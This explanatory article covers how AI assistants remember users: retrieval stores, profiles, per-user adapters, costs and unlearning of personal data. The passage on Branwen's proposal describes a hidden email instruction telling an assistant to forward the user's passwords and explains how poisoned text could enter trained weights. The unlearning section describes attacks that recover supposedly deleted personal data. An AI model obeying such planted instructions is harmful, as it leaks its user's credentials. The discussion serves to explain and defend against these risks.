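# Personal memory in AI assistants: retrieval stores, model weights, memory poisoning and consent

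## How an assistant remembers a user

Personal memory in an AI assistant is whatever carries information about a user from one conversation into the next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that take in text and produce a continuation of it. Early versions of these assistants carried nothing over. In 2023, ChatGPT users had to copy their own details by hand into each new chat, Khemani (2026) recalls in *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, a talk based on a year of reverse engineering consumer assistants. ChatGPT got its first memory feature in April 2024, according to OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral now offer memory features too.

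Developers can personalize an assistant in two ways. They can store records about the user outside the model and include the relevant ones in the model's input, or they can train a small part of the model on the user's data. The products described below rely on stored records.

### Why the text has to be supplied again

A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights, and conversations don't change them once the company puts the model into service. All users share one set of weights, which is what "shared model" means from here on.

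Anything specific to a conversation must be in the context window, the text that the model can process at one time. Engineers measure its size in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window holds the company's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the software has added. Even within a single chat, the model can use what the user typed ten minutes ago only because the software includes the earlier turns with the new message.

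When a user opens a new chat, the transcript is empty and the model's weights are unchanged, so neither contains a fact the user mentioned last week. For the assistant to use that fact, software must have saved it and must add it back to the context window.

One user's emails and photos often exceed even Gemini 3's 1-million-token context window by orders of magnitude, according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's description of its own system. Google therefore uses "context packing", in which the system selects and condenses the personal data that seems relevant to each request and places it in the window.

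### Store, write function, retrieval function

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines a memory system as a triple (S, W, R).

- S is the memory store, the set of records that persists between conversations.
- W is the write function, W: C → S. It takes the current context C and produces an update to the store.
- R is the retrieval function, R: Q → P(E). It takes a query Q and returns some subset of the stored entries E. (P(E) is the set of all possible subsets, including the empty one.)

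In a product, the memory writer carries out W and the retriever carries out R. Dash and colleagues study agents, systems that both answer questions and take actions, but the notation fits a chat assistant just as well. Their definition doesn't specify the form of a record, which could be a sentence, a page of notes or a whole transcript.

An invented user, Ruth, asks her assistant in March to help her write to her dentist about an abscess. She mentions that penicillin gave her hives as a child and that her doctor told her to avoid it. The memory writer adds a record to the store saying "User is allergic to penicillin." In doing so, it has already interpreted what Ruth said, turning her account of a reaction and her doctor's advice into a diagnosis. The rest of the chat, including the abscess, may never enter the store.

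When many systems store a record, they also compute an embedding of it and save the two together. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a separate model produces from a piece of text. That model is trained so that texts on related subjects get similar lists.

In September Ruth opens a new chat and types: "I've been given amoxicillin for my sinuses, anything I should know?" The retriever computes an embedding of this message and compares it with the embedding of every record. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors u and v:

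cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Values near 1 mean the vectors point the same way. In a made-up example with three-number embeddings, Ruth's question is (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), the allergy record is (0.9, 0.3, 0.1), and another record, "User prefers short replies", is (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). The question scores 0.97 against the allergy record and 0.31 against the preference record. The retriever returns either the highest-scoring records, perhaps the top five, or all those above some threshold.

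The software then puts the sentence about penicillin into the context window, ahead of Ruth's question, and the model writes its answer. Amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, a fact the model can supply from its weights because it appears many times in the training data. The information about Ruth's allergy comes from the store. With both facts, the assistant can tell her not to take the first dose before she has spoken to the doctor or pharmacist about her allergy. A plain keyword search for the terms in Ruth's question would have missed the record, because she never used the word "penicillin".

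Embedding search can also miss important records. Vector similarity measures how related two texts are, but not which record matters most or whether a record is true. If Ruth asks instead what she can safely drink while on her new tablets, a dozen records about wine may outrank the one about her allergy. If the allergy record isn't retrieved, it has no effect on the answer, and Ruth gets the same reply a stranger would.

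### What the products keep

Real assistants combine several kinds of memory, and not all of them use embeddings. An assistant could recall Ruth's allergy in a later conversation through any of the following.

The simplest form of memory is a list of saved facts, each a short statement that the user can read and delete. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes saved memories as details that the user asks ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saves as useful context. OpenAI stores them separately from the chats they came from. According to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025), Meta AI began saving similar details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger at the end of 2024. Claude now saves individual topics during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. By default, it would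 not save Ruth's allergy, because Anthropic leaves out health information unless the user opts in.

Standing instructions are text the user writes to tell the assistant what it should know and how it should respond. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot (the assistant in Microsoft's office software) have a "custom instructions" feature. If Ruth puts her allergy there, the assistant doesn't need a memory writer to detect it.

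A product can also keep old chats and search them. Claude does this when a user asks what they discussed before. The method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant text and adds it to the context window before the model answers. Anthropic shows the user each search as a step in the conversation. An advantage of searching transcripts is that they keep Ruth's original wording, including the details about the hives and the doctor's advice. ChatGPT also draws on past chats, but OpenAI says it looks for relevant context only when this is likely to improve the response.

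An automatically written profile is further from what the user typed. In a process OpenAI calls "dreaming", a background program reviews many conversations and writes an up-to-date profile of the user without the user requesting it. OpenAI introduced dreaming in April 2025 to supplement the saved list, and in 2026 built a new memory system on it, partly because saved facts go stale. In OpenAI's example, a record that the user is going to Singapore in July should change after the trip to say that the user went.

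This kind of synthesis can also introduce false information. Khemani got ChatGPT to reveal its profile of him, which listed trips to both Thailand and Turkey in 2025, with overlapping dates. He had used ChatGPT to choose between the two countries and had gone to Thailand, but he had never been to Turkey. The background process had recorded a trip he only considered as one he took. This is a single user's report, but the error is a natural one for a program that compresses months of conversation into a few pages. The same kind of error could turn a worried question about a drug allergy into a record that the user has one.

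Finally, connected apps let the assistant read personal data stored elsewhere. Google's *Personal Intelligence* explains that Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube if the user links them, and ChatGPT can use connected sources such as Gmail on some plans. Most of this material was written for other purposes. Ruth's allergy, for example, might be in an email from a clinic. Meta AI's answers can similarly reflect a user's age, gender and interests, and Meta infers those interests from activity across its products, including the ads the user views.

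### Retrieval without vector search

Khemani found that ChatGPT included a profile of almost 4,000 tokens in full in every new conversation. Simon Willison, a software developer, had reached the same conclusion in May 2025, drawing on an investigation by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Before examining the products, Khemani had shared the common assumption that an assistant's memory works like the pipeline in Ruth's example, which cuts conversations into pieces, embeds them and searches them for each message. His and Willison's accounts are reconstructions by outsiders, and Khemani's method cannot rule out a vector database behind the scenes. OpenAI has also changed its system since.

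Anthropic's documentation describes memory systems in which R, in the notation above, is close to trivial because it returns the same text whatever the query is. Claude's older memory design, which Anthropic has replaced for most users but keeps for some Enterprise customers, rewrites a summary of past chats every 24 hours and uses it as context for every new conversation outside a project. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, starts each session by loading plain text files of instructions written by the user and notes Claude wrote for itself. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25KB of Claude's notes.

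Google's approach is closer to the textbook pipeline. Venkatachary describes a model that issues its own searches over the user's data and relies on dense retrieval, or search by embeddings. When a user asks for restaurants near their hotel, Gemini searches recent emails for the booking, then looks for past restaurant reservations to infer what the user likes.

The errors a user meets depend partly on whether the assistant includes a profile in every prompt or searches stored records. If the profile lists the user's allergy, every prompt will include it, even when the question has nothing to do with allergies. But the profile has to be short. Search can cover years of material, but it misses relevant records that look unrelated to the question.

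### Training for one user

An assistant can instead store what it learns about a user in the model's weights. *A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (Zhang, Bo and colleagues, 2024) divides memory into a textual form and a parametric one, meaning memory held in the weights. For a single person, the practical version is a per-user adapter, usually made by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA replaces a chosen matrix W, one of the many large weight matrices in a language model, with W' = W + BA. (W here is a matrix, not the write function.) If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is a small number such as 8. Training on Ruth's data adjusts the numbers in B and A and leaves W unchanged for everyone else. When d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, W contains about 16.8 million numbers and B and A together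 contain 65,536, which is 1/256 as many, so a company could plausibly store an adapter for each user and load it when that user appears. If training has captured Ruth's penicillin allergy, it is spread over the numbers in B and A together with everything else in her data, and no single entry can be read as "penicillin".

### Same weights, different reading

The approach based on records has no settled name, but "data-based individuation" describes it, because users' assistants have the same weights and differ in the data they read. Suppose a second user, Tom, is a vegetarian with no allergies and asks the same question about amoxicillin as Ruth. The model's answer y to a message x comes from a probability distribution p(y | x, m; θ), where θ is the weights and m is the text that the retriever has supplied. Ruth and Tom share θ and, in this case, x, so only m differs. If an engineer swapped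 their two stores, Ruth would get Tom's assistant. With adapters, swapping the stores would not be enough, since θ would differ too.

An assistant can change even when its model's weights stay fixed. Khemani points out that a running profile forms a loop, because it shapes conversations that supply new information for its next update. He calls this continual learning outside the weights. Two features of current products fit this description. Google says that Personal Intelligence works with every model a user can select in Gemini, and Anthropic lets users export their Claude memory as text and import memories from other companies' assistants. Neither would be straightforward if the memory consisted of adjustments to one particular model.

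Personal data can still be used in training. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the relevant setting is on. Google does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but Venkatachary says it does train on material including prompts, responses, and the summaries and excerpts used to answer those prompts. This training changes the model shared by all users and does not create a separate one for each person.

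A developer who stores memories as records still has to decide where to keep them, and the location determines who can inspect a fact and what it takes to remove it. Microsoft tells administrators that 365 Copilot keeps its memories in a hidden folder of the user's Exchange mailbox so that the mailbox's encryption and security policies cover them. A fact that Gemini reads from Gmail stays in Gmail and may also be stored in the chat where it came up. An adapter would store the fact in a file of weights.

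The builder also has to decide who may write to the assistant's memory. Mistral's *What is the Memories feature?* says that its assistant Vibe saves only what the user has explicitly stated, not inferences. Microsoft 365 Copilot saves details automatically and draws inferences from earlier chats, and ChatGPT's background process needs no prompting from the user. Ruth typed the sentence about penicillin herself, but once her mailbox is connected, the assistant can also read whatever other people send her. The builder has to decide whether any of that may become a record about Ruth.

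## Accuracy and cost: retrieved memories compared with per-user training

A company that wants an assistant to remember Ruth's penicillin allergy can save a sentence about it or train an adapter on the chat in which she mentioned it. Researchers have compared the two approaches on factual recall, imitation of a user's writing, and cost. Adapters have done best at imitating how a person writes. Retrieval has been the safer choice for facts, mainly because an adapter tends to invent an answer when the user never supplied one. Most of the experiments use small open models and fictional users, so their percentages may not hold for the much larger models in commercial assistants.

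### Seven tasks built on real documents

*Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) tested both methods on LaMP, a benchmark of seven tasks that come with documents from individual users. The tasks include choosing which of two papers a researcher would cite, predicting the star rating a reviewer gave, and writing a subject line for someone's email. The study first appeared in 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest, because it used only one model, the 11-billion-parameter FlanT5-XXL, and limited its input to 512 tokens.

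Salemi and Zamani tested retrieval by using software to pick four of the user's documents and add them to the prompt. They tested training by making a separate LoRA adapter for each user from that user's documents alone. Compared with the same model without personalization, retrieval improved scores by 14.92% on average, adapters by 1.07%, and both together by 15.98%.

The results behind these averages varied widely by task. Retrieval raised accuracy on the citation task from 50.2%, about chance, to 67.2%, but made almost no difference on titles for scholarly papers. The best adapter reached only 50.6% on citations, but that task was a poor test of training because the users' files contained no examples of citation choices. Salemi and Zamani instead trained the adapters to write a paper's abstract from its title, hoping this would help with citations.

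Adapters also had very little data to learn from. The average user had about 16 documents in the tweet task, 56 in the email task and 205 in the news task. Even the smallest adapter took up 55 MB, which is millions of adjustable numbers. Training made 50 passes over the same few documents, changing those numbers to reduce the model's error in predicting the user's text. With only 16 tweets, many different settings reduce the error about equally well, and most of them capture accidents of those tweets rather than the user's habits. Retrieval avoids this problem because it doesn't have to estimate anything about the user. It gives an example to a model that already learned to follow examples during its general training.

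Salemi and Zamani found some support for this explanation. In five of the seven tasks, adapters helped more often when the user had more documents. Retrieval showed the opposite pattern, probably because a larger collection gives the retriever more chances to pick the wrong items. These are correlations across users, though, and the researchers didn't vary the amount of data for any one user.

Adapters made their largest gain on the email task, raising a word-overlap score from 0.335 to 0.343, while retrieval alone reached 0.433. Salemi and Zamani suggest that training helped here because the emails came from a private collection that was not in FlanT5's training data, whereas much of the public material probably was. If they are right, public benchmarks understate how much training on personal data could help.

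*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan et al., 2024) reports more favourable results for training. Its method, OPPU ("One PEFT Per User"), also gives each user an adapter, and it beat methods that only change the prompt on a slightly different set of LaMP tasks, without the private emails. But Tan and colleagues tested it on the users with the longest histories, the group for whom Salemi and Zamani's correlation predicts the most benefit. OPPU can also add retrieved history to the prompt, so its best results partly reflect the combination of training and retrieval. Both studies are consistent with adapters helping new users little and users with long histories more.

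### Changing a few table rows instead of every calculation

Adapters have another weakness that more data would not fix. An adapter's weights affect the processing of every token, whatever the subject, so training that makes "penicillin" more likely after "Ruth is allergic to" also slightly changes how the model continues a sentence about the French Revolution.

Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, measured this side effect on a model with 1.22 billion parameters. Li invented 20 users, trained an adapter on each one's facts, and tested how well the model predicted ordinary, unrelated text. The measure was bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The model scored about 0.73 without an adapter. The adapters raised this by an average of 1.784, more than tripling it.

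Li's alternative uses Engram, a type of model with a large lookup table alongside its usual layers. At certain layers, a fixed formula converts the last few tokens into row numbers, and the model adds the contents of those rows to its calculation. To store the name of a user's doctor, Li changes the rows that the phrase "My doctor's name is Dr." maps to. The server swaps in these rows when that user sends a request and restores the originals afterwards. Text that doesn't contain the phrase doesn't use the changed rows. With the same users and the same model, these local edits added only 0.00005 bits per byte.

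Averaged over three training runs, the adapters caused about 33,000 times as much extra loss as the table edits. The experiments show that this is a ratio of losses, although the abstract describes it as a saving in memory footprint. An adapter takes about 161 times as much storage as a table of edits for 100 facts (14.2 MB compared with 88 KB).

The damage also depends on the model. Li asked indirect questions, which require the assistant to use a fact rather than just repeat it, as Ruth's question about amoxicillin does. On the small model, which had no training in following instructions, adapters made performance worse for 85% of users. On four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they made it worse for at most 20%, and average accuracy was 9 to 22 percentage points higher than with a model that knew nothing about the user. Li argues that stronger models still have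 the extra loss on unrelated text but can absorb it. Commercial assistants use instruction-tuned models, so the tripled loss is a reason to test them for side effects, but it doesn't predict how an adapter would affect them.

Li makes the stronger claim that local edits overtake retrieval once there are more than about 100 facts, but the experiment doesn't establish this for a single user. Each invented user had 34 facts, and the user's table held those 34 throughout. Li enlarged the collection to as many as 1,000 facts by adding other invented users' facts to the pool the retriever had to search, which made the retriever's task harder but didn't change the table's.

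Under those conditions, Li's table edits answered 44% of indirect questions at every pool size when combined with a single adapter shared by all users. The adapter had learned from other people's data how to reason from personal facts. A separate 3-billion-parameter model with retrieved facts started at 55% or better and dropped below 44% as the pool grew past 100. But a product that keeps each person's store separate would never search other people's facts. When Li paired retrieval with the same shared adapter, accuracy fell from 54% to 47% as the pool grew but stayed above that of the table edits at every size.

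In a different test, on a smaller model, Li loaded one user's table with more facts. The model's first choice of answer was right 68% of the time with 100 facts but 35% of the time with 1,000, because the rows interfere with one another when the model reads many of them together. On this evidence, local edits don't beat retrieval for a person with a long history.

The table also depends heavily on wording. After Li stored a fact under "My favorite spice is", the model missed it when the prompt said "I love the spice". Storing the fact under every expected phrasing fixed this, but someone has to predict the phrasings. On reworded questions, that method scored 96.9%, compared with 60% to 75% for retrieval. The table can't join two facts either. When a user's doctor and that doctor's employer were stored as separate entries, the model could say where the doctor worked in only 12.9% of the cases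 that actually required connecting the two. A company can't add the table to an existing assistant, because the model has to learn to use it during its original training. Li had to train four small models from scratch.

### Style, and facts the user never gave

A memory system also has to recognise what it doesn't know. If Ruth has never mentioned a peanut allergy and asks whether she has, the correct answer is no, but an assistant that has learned she has some kind of allergy might well say yes.

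Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, tested for this error, with a peanut allergy as one of the examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote conversation histories for 50 invented people and then 12 questions about each person, some about facts in the history and some about facts absent from it. Deng trained an adapter for each person on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and compared it with the same model using retrieval. The retrieval prompt included an instruction to say "no, we have not discussed that" if the retrieved text wasn't relevant, so Deng also ran the adapters with a matching instruction.

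| Method | Correct when the fact is in the history | Correct when the fact is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 73.7% | 8.7% |
| Adapter with the instruction | 70.7% | 53.3% |
| Retrieval with the instruction | 35.3% | 99.0% |

Without the instruction, the adapters nearly always produced made-up answers. The instruction eliminated about half of these and reduced recall only slightly. A model using retrieval can check the retrieved passages and find no mention of peanuts, whereas an adapter gives it nothing comparable to check.

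Retrieval also has a serious weakness in this table, since it missed almost two thirds of the facts in the history. (Deng's introduction gives the adapter's recall as 56.3%, not 73.7%, but either figure is higher than retrieval's.) The instruction to deny irrelevant matters may have led the model to deny true ones. The adapter with the instruction scored higher on Deng's combined measure, at 0.611 to 0.521. A builder therefore has to decide whether forgetting a fact or inventing one is worse. For a restaurant recommendation, a forgotten preference and an invented one do about equal harm. When Ruth asks about antibiotics, an assistant that fails to recall her allergy leaves her where she was before she asked, but one that invents a reassuring history could lead her to take the drug.

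The adapters seem to use the same parts to recall real facts and to invent false ones. When Deng set part of each adapter to zero in layers 21 to 35 of the model, correct denials rose by 33 percentage points, but recall of real facts fell by 20. It is therefore unlikely that an engineer could remove the inventions without also losing some recall.

For writing style, however, per-user training worked better than retrieval. Deng trained adapters on the work of 50 authors and measured how well the model predicted passages it hadn't seen. The adapters improved prediction by 0.473 nats per token, which means the model gave the correct next token about 1.6 times as much probability on average. Retrieval improved it by 0.060 nats, or about 1.06 times. The adapter was better for all 50 authors. Style shows up in thousands of small choices, and five retrieved passages contain only a sample of them.

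This advantage may not be general. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it shrank to 0.003 nats per token, which is effectively zero, while the gap in recognising absent facts grew from 46 percentage points to 79. AI judges also disagreed about the style result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the adapter's text in 59.8% of 750 blind comparisons, but Amazon's Nova Premier preferred it in 45.9%.

Deng's test on real data is harder to interpret. On LaMP's product reviews, the adapters predicted 31.5% of the ratings correctly, whereas always guessing the most common rating would have scored 59.5%. Deng blames the model's failure to follow the required format and reports that forcing it to answer with a digit from 1 to 5 raised accuracy to 100%. But only about a fifth of the original answers broke the format, and perfect prediction of other people's ratings is hard to believe. Until someone repeats the test,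 it is weak evidence for or against adapters.

### Nightly training against repeated summaries

If adapters have too little training data, one remedy is to generate more. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) describe a three-step system they built to do this overnight.

1. Claude Sonnet 4 reads the user's conversations three times and lists the facts worth keeping.
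2. For each fact, Claude writes 20 short conversations in which a user asks about the matter and an assistant answers correctly. Because the three readings overlap, most pieces of knowledge end up in 40 to 60 such conversations.
3. The system trains a rank-16 adapter on the results, about 18,000 examples for each user, and in the morning the assistant starts with an empty context window.

The comparison was with compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. Coding assistants such as Claude Code do this so that work can continue when a conversation outgrows the context window. Dennis and colleagues started with ten simulated software projects, each with a conversation of at least 50,000 tokens. Three times, they shrank the text to a sixth of its length and then added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project. Then they asked 1,146 questions about the original conversations.

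The model answered 36.8% of questions correctly after three rounds of compaction and 80.4% after training. With the full original conversation in the prompt it got 90.1%, and with no information it got 11.8%. Most of the loss from compaction came in the first round, when accuracy fell to 43.2%. Compaction kept 62.0% of the user's general working preferences but only 31.5% of project facts, such as the address of a database. Training kept 94.3% of the preferences and 78.2% of the project facts.

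These results show that repeated summarizing is a bad way to preserve details. They don't show that training is better than retrieval, because Dennis and colleagues had no retrieval baseline. In their first step, Claude extracted about 920 facts per project. At an assumed 30 tokens each, the list would be about 28,000 tokens long, roughly half the length of the original conversation. Searching that list, or putting all of it in the prompt, would have tested whether the improvement came from storing facts in weights or from making a careful list of them.

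Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the conversations, extracted the facts, produced the training examples, set the test questions and graded the answers. The kinds of facts Claude tends to extract would therefore be likely to appear in both the training data and the test. The researchers chose the length of training based on scores on the same test questions, which probably inflates the result a little. They also didn't check whether the adapters had weakened the model's general abilities.

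Even so, the experiment addresses part of the objection to adapters that Salemi and Zamani's results raised. A model can learn a fact about a user from documents that another model writes, so the user doesn't need to have written thousands of them. Real users' conversations will be messier than Claude's simulations, though, and about a fifth of the answers were still wrong. Deng's results suggest that such errors may be confident inventions.

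### A model trained on one person

The experiments so far treat memory as a list of facts or a sample of someone's prose. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who has long written about language models, wants an assistant that learns a person's judgment. In *Guardian Angels* (2026), he proposes training a model on everything available about one person, including emails, chat logs and past sessions, until it can predict what that person would say or choose. He has founded a startup to build such systems, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

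Branwen has several objections to assistants with fixed weights. Context windows are too small for a lifetime of emails and reading. Retrieval struggles with "unknown unknowns", useful material that nothing in the request would lead a search to find, such as a user's allergy when she asks what she can safely drink. Branwen also believes that examples in a prompt mostly help a model identify something it already learned in training, so 100,000 tokens of a person's writing won't make it write like that person if it never learned to. And when a user spends an hour correcting such a model, its weights don't change.

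As a remedy, Branwen proposes dynamic evaluation, in which the model keeps training on new text as it arrives. To keep the model from losing older skills, the system would mix in a small share of general training data, perhaps 5%. The model would also ask its user questions, chosen to teach it as much as possible. Branwen estimates that this would cost more than three times as much as ordinary use, because a training step takes about three times the computation of running the model. He suggests that builders aim for a service costing more than $1,000 a month.

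Branwen accepts that ordinary fine-tuning often works less well than putting the same text in the prompt. A model trained on one statement of a fact tends to learn only one way to recall it, so it may fail to answer a question that approaches the fact differently. He recommends adding paraphrases and generated questions to the training data, and Dennis and colleagues' results support this. Deng's style result on Qwen also fits his view, but the failure to repeat it on Llama does not.

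His essay includes no measurements comparing a trained model with a good memory store. He planned a first prototype for the summer of 2026, using his own writing: more than a million chat messages and several million words of essays and notes. Very few people have written that much. If the prototype works for him, it will still have to work for someone like Ruth, who has only written some letters and asked about her sinuses.

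Branwen also thinks that a personal model would be harder to trick. A general assistant serves everyone, so a hidden instruction to forward the user's passwords in an email could be a legitimate request from somebody. He argues that a model that has learned to act like one particular person would find the email suspicious, as that person would. He presents this as speculation and has not tested it.

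There is a difficulty that this argument doesn't address. Branwen wants the model to train on a log of everything relevant, including documents it has taken in, and some of those documents will come from other people. The usual training method minimizes a loss of this form:

L = −Σ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is a token in the log, p is the probability the model gave it, and wₜ is its weight in training. If every wₜ is 1, the formula doesn't depend on who wrote a sentence or whether it is true, so a sentence in a scammer's email counts as much as one Ruth wrote. Even a model that would have dismissed the email on reading it could become more likely to repeat its claims after training on it.

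An engineer can set wₜ to 0 for text that the user didn't write. But then the model may fail to learn from an email in which Ruth's clinic confirms her allergy. False claims can also get in by another route. If the assistant once believed the scammer's email and repeated the claim in its reply, training on the assistant's replies would include it. (Deng's adapters trained on the assistant's side of the conversations only.)

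Dennis and colleagues' method could make this problem worse, because if its extraction step accepted a false statement as fact, the system would write 20 or more conversations confirming it. They acknowledge that errors in the day's conversations can end up in the weights, and they didn't measure whether the training changes what the model refuses to do. Personal training might make a model better at resisting instructions in its prompt, as Branwen hopes, but the log it learns from would still need protection, just as a memory store does.

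### Storage and running costs

Both methods need little storage. For example, a model with 32 layers might have a rank-16 adapter on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each layer. The adapter needs 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers for each matrix, or 8.39 million for all 64. At two bytes per number, it takes up 16.8 MB.

Suppose the assistant keeps 500 facts about the user as text. Each fact takes 200 bytes, and its embedding of 1,024 numbers at four bytes each adds 4,096 bytes. The total is 500 × 4,296 bytes, or about 2.1 MB, of which the text takes only 100 KB. For a million users, the company would store 16.8 TB of adapters or 2.1 TB of records. The adapter stays the same size however much the user tells the assistant, so the records would become larger than the adapter at about 3,900 facts.

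Records have a recurring cost that adapters avoid, because the model must process the retrieved text again for each message. A 200-byte fact is about 50 tokens. Suppose the user sends 30 messages a day and the company pays $1 per million input tokens, though actual prices vary widely. The table shows the cost of including different amounts of personal information with every message. The middle row uses the size of the ChatGPT profile that Khemani found.

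| Text included with each message | Tokens per message | Tokens per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five retrieved facts | 250 | 2.7 million | $2.74 |
| A profile | 4,000 | 43.8 million | $43.80 |
| All 500 facts | 25,000 | 274 million | $274 |

Dennis and colleagues estimate that their nightly process costs about $5 per user per night, or $1,825 a year, including the rented processor and Claude's work in preparing the examples. At the assumed price, a user would have to send 200 messages a day before nightly training became cheaper than including all 500 facts with each message. The user would have to send 20,000 messages a day before it became cheaper than including five retrieved facts.

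The comparison is rough, because building a memory store also takes some model time to decide what to save. A company could train weekly, or a user could run the training at home, where it took 8.2 hours on a high-end gaming graphics card. Training can also take less time: Salemi and Zamani made 37,560 adapters in a little over 10,000 hours of processor time, or about 16 minutes each. But those adapters improved results by only about 1%, so the time saved does little to strengthen the case for per-user training.

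Neither method is clearly faster. Retrieval adds a search before the answer and lengthens the prompt, which then takes longer to process. An adapter must be in the processor's memory before the model can use it, and a server that handles many users at once needs special software to apply a different adapter to each request. The methods differ more in how they handle updates. When Ruth changes her phone number, the memory writer replaces one line of text. An adapter must be retrained to learn the new number, and when the company moves to a new model, it generally has to retrain every user's adapter.

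### What to keep in records and what to train

Facts that must be exact or that change often belong in records. For exact facts, such as Ruth's allergy, her doctor's name and the date of her appointment, it also matters that the assistant can tell when it has no answer. The few critical facts, such as the allergy, can go in a short list that the model reads every time, which takes little extra compute.

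The choice is less clear for preferences. Dennis and colleagues' adapters scored 94.3% on retaining general preferences about how to work. But a preference such as "change only what I asked you to change" takes about ten tokens to state, and a user can put it in a standing instruction. An adapter is more attractive when the user can't put the preference into words, as with the rhythm of their prose or the kind of joke they would cut from a draft.

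That makes writing style the best current case for personal weights, for users who have written a lot and want drafts that sound like them. The case is still tentative because the evidence comes mainly from one 4-billion-parameter model, and the result didn't hold on the second model Deng tried. Builders should pair a style adapter with retrieval for facts and check how the adapter affects responses to questions the user's history can't answer.

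A shared model can be trained once to use personal facts for every user. For example, Ruth's assistant has to infer that her penicillin allergy rules out amoxicillin, and every other user with that allergy needs the same inference. Li's shared adapter learned this kind of reasoning from ten invented users and applied it to twenty others. Retrieval gave better answers with the adapter than without it on the same model, and no user needed their own weights.

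## Isolation, deletion and safety testing when user data enters the weights

Li trained the shared adapter on data for ten invented people. If a real person asked to have her data removed from an adapter like this, the only sure method would be to retrain it without her data. If she had her own adapter, Li could remove her data by deleting that adapter's file.

Discussions of assistants that "learn from their users" often confuse external records and per-user adapters with shared training, in which a company trains one set of weights on many users' data and uses it for everyone. Only external records keep user data out of weights altogether.

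A product can combine these designs. If Ruth uses ChatGPT with both memory and the model-improvement setting on, her penicillin allergy may be in a saved record and may also have gone into OpenAI's training data. Deleting the record does not change weights OpenAI has already trained.

### Why a company can't subtract one user

Training changes a model's weights in a long series of small steps:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(zₜ; θₜ)

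θₜ is the weights at step t, zₜ is the text for that step, and ℓ is the model's error in predicting it. ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Each step starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced, so if Ruth's message came at step 100, it also altered every later step.

A toy model with a single weight shows why it is difficult to remove one person's data after training. Suppose each step moves the weight halfway towards the next number in the training data, starting from 0. Ruth's number is 4, which moves the weight to 2. Tom's number is 2, so the weight stays there. Subtracting Ruth's step from the final weight gives 0, but training on Tom's number alone would have given 1. In a model with billions of weights, the dependable way to remove Ruth's influence is to retrain from the start without her data.

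*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines exact unlearning as producing a model equivalent to one that never trained on the data. Retraining without the data achieves this, but *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes it as computationally prohibitive for modern language models. A company could save up deletion requests and leave the data out of its next model, but the users' data would stay in the current model until then.

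Retraining also leaves copies of the old model unchanged, so anyone who kept the earlier weights still has whatever those weights contained. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports data extraction even after exact unlearning.

### What approximate unlearning can show

In approximate unlearning, engineers train the existing model a little further to undo what it learned from certain data. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the general form of many such methods as a quantity to maximize:

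L = (average of ℓ over the forget set) + λ × (average of R over the retain set)

The forget set holds the text to remove, and ℓ is the model's error on it, so a larger L makes the model worse at producing that text. The retain set is a sample of other data. R rewards the model for behaving normally on it, and λ sets how much R counts.

Hu and colleagues tested whether five unlearning methods removed personal data or only hid it. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a Canadian social insurance number. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to repeat these details word for word, then applied the methods to a small selection of them.

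One method, gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, seemed to work perfectly on postcodes because the 7-billion-parameter model produced nonsense when asked for one. The researchers then restricted its output to the letter-and-digit pattern of Canadian postcodes and, at each position, took the character the model rated least likely. This recovered nearly 97% of the forgotten postcodes, measured by matching characters.

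The trick works because the unlearning made the probability of the right answers too low. A model that was never trained on Ruth's blood type should spread its probability over the eight possible types, so if one type has a probability of almost zero, it is probably hers. When Hu and colleagues tried the same trick on a model they had trained without the forgotten facts, its answers stayed near chance.

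Another method trained the model to reply with refusals such as "I don't know." Its error score for years of birth was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model could output only valid years, the score fell to 0.03, so the refusals had hidden information that was almost entirely intact. Negative preference optimization, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, resisted extraction best, but a search through the model's most likely postcodes still came closer to the truth than random guesses.

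These attacks need the model's internal probabilities. Most users never see these, but the company that promises deletion has them, and so does anyone who steals or downloads the weights. The postcode test covered only five of the invented people.

Forgetting can also depend on the language of the question. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) removed facts about fictitious authors from Llama 3 in English and then asked about them in other languages. The model passed their test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Roman letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script.

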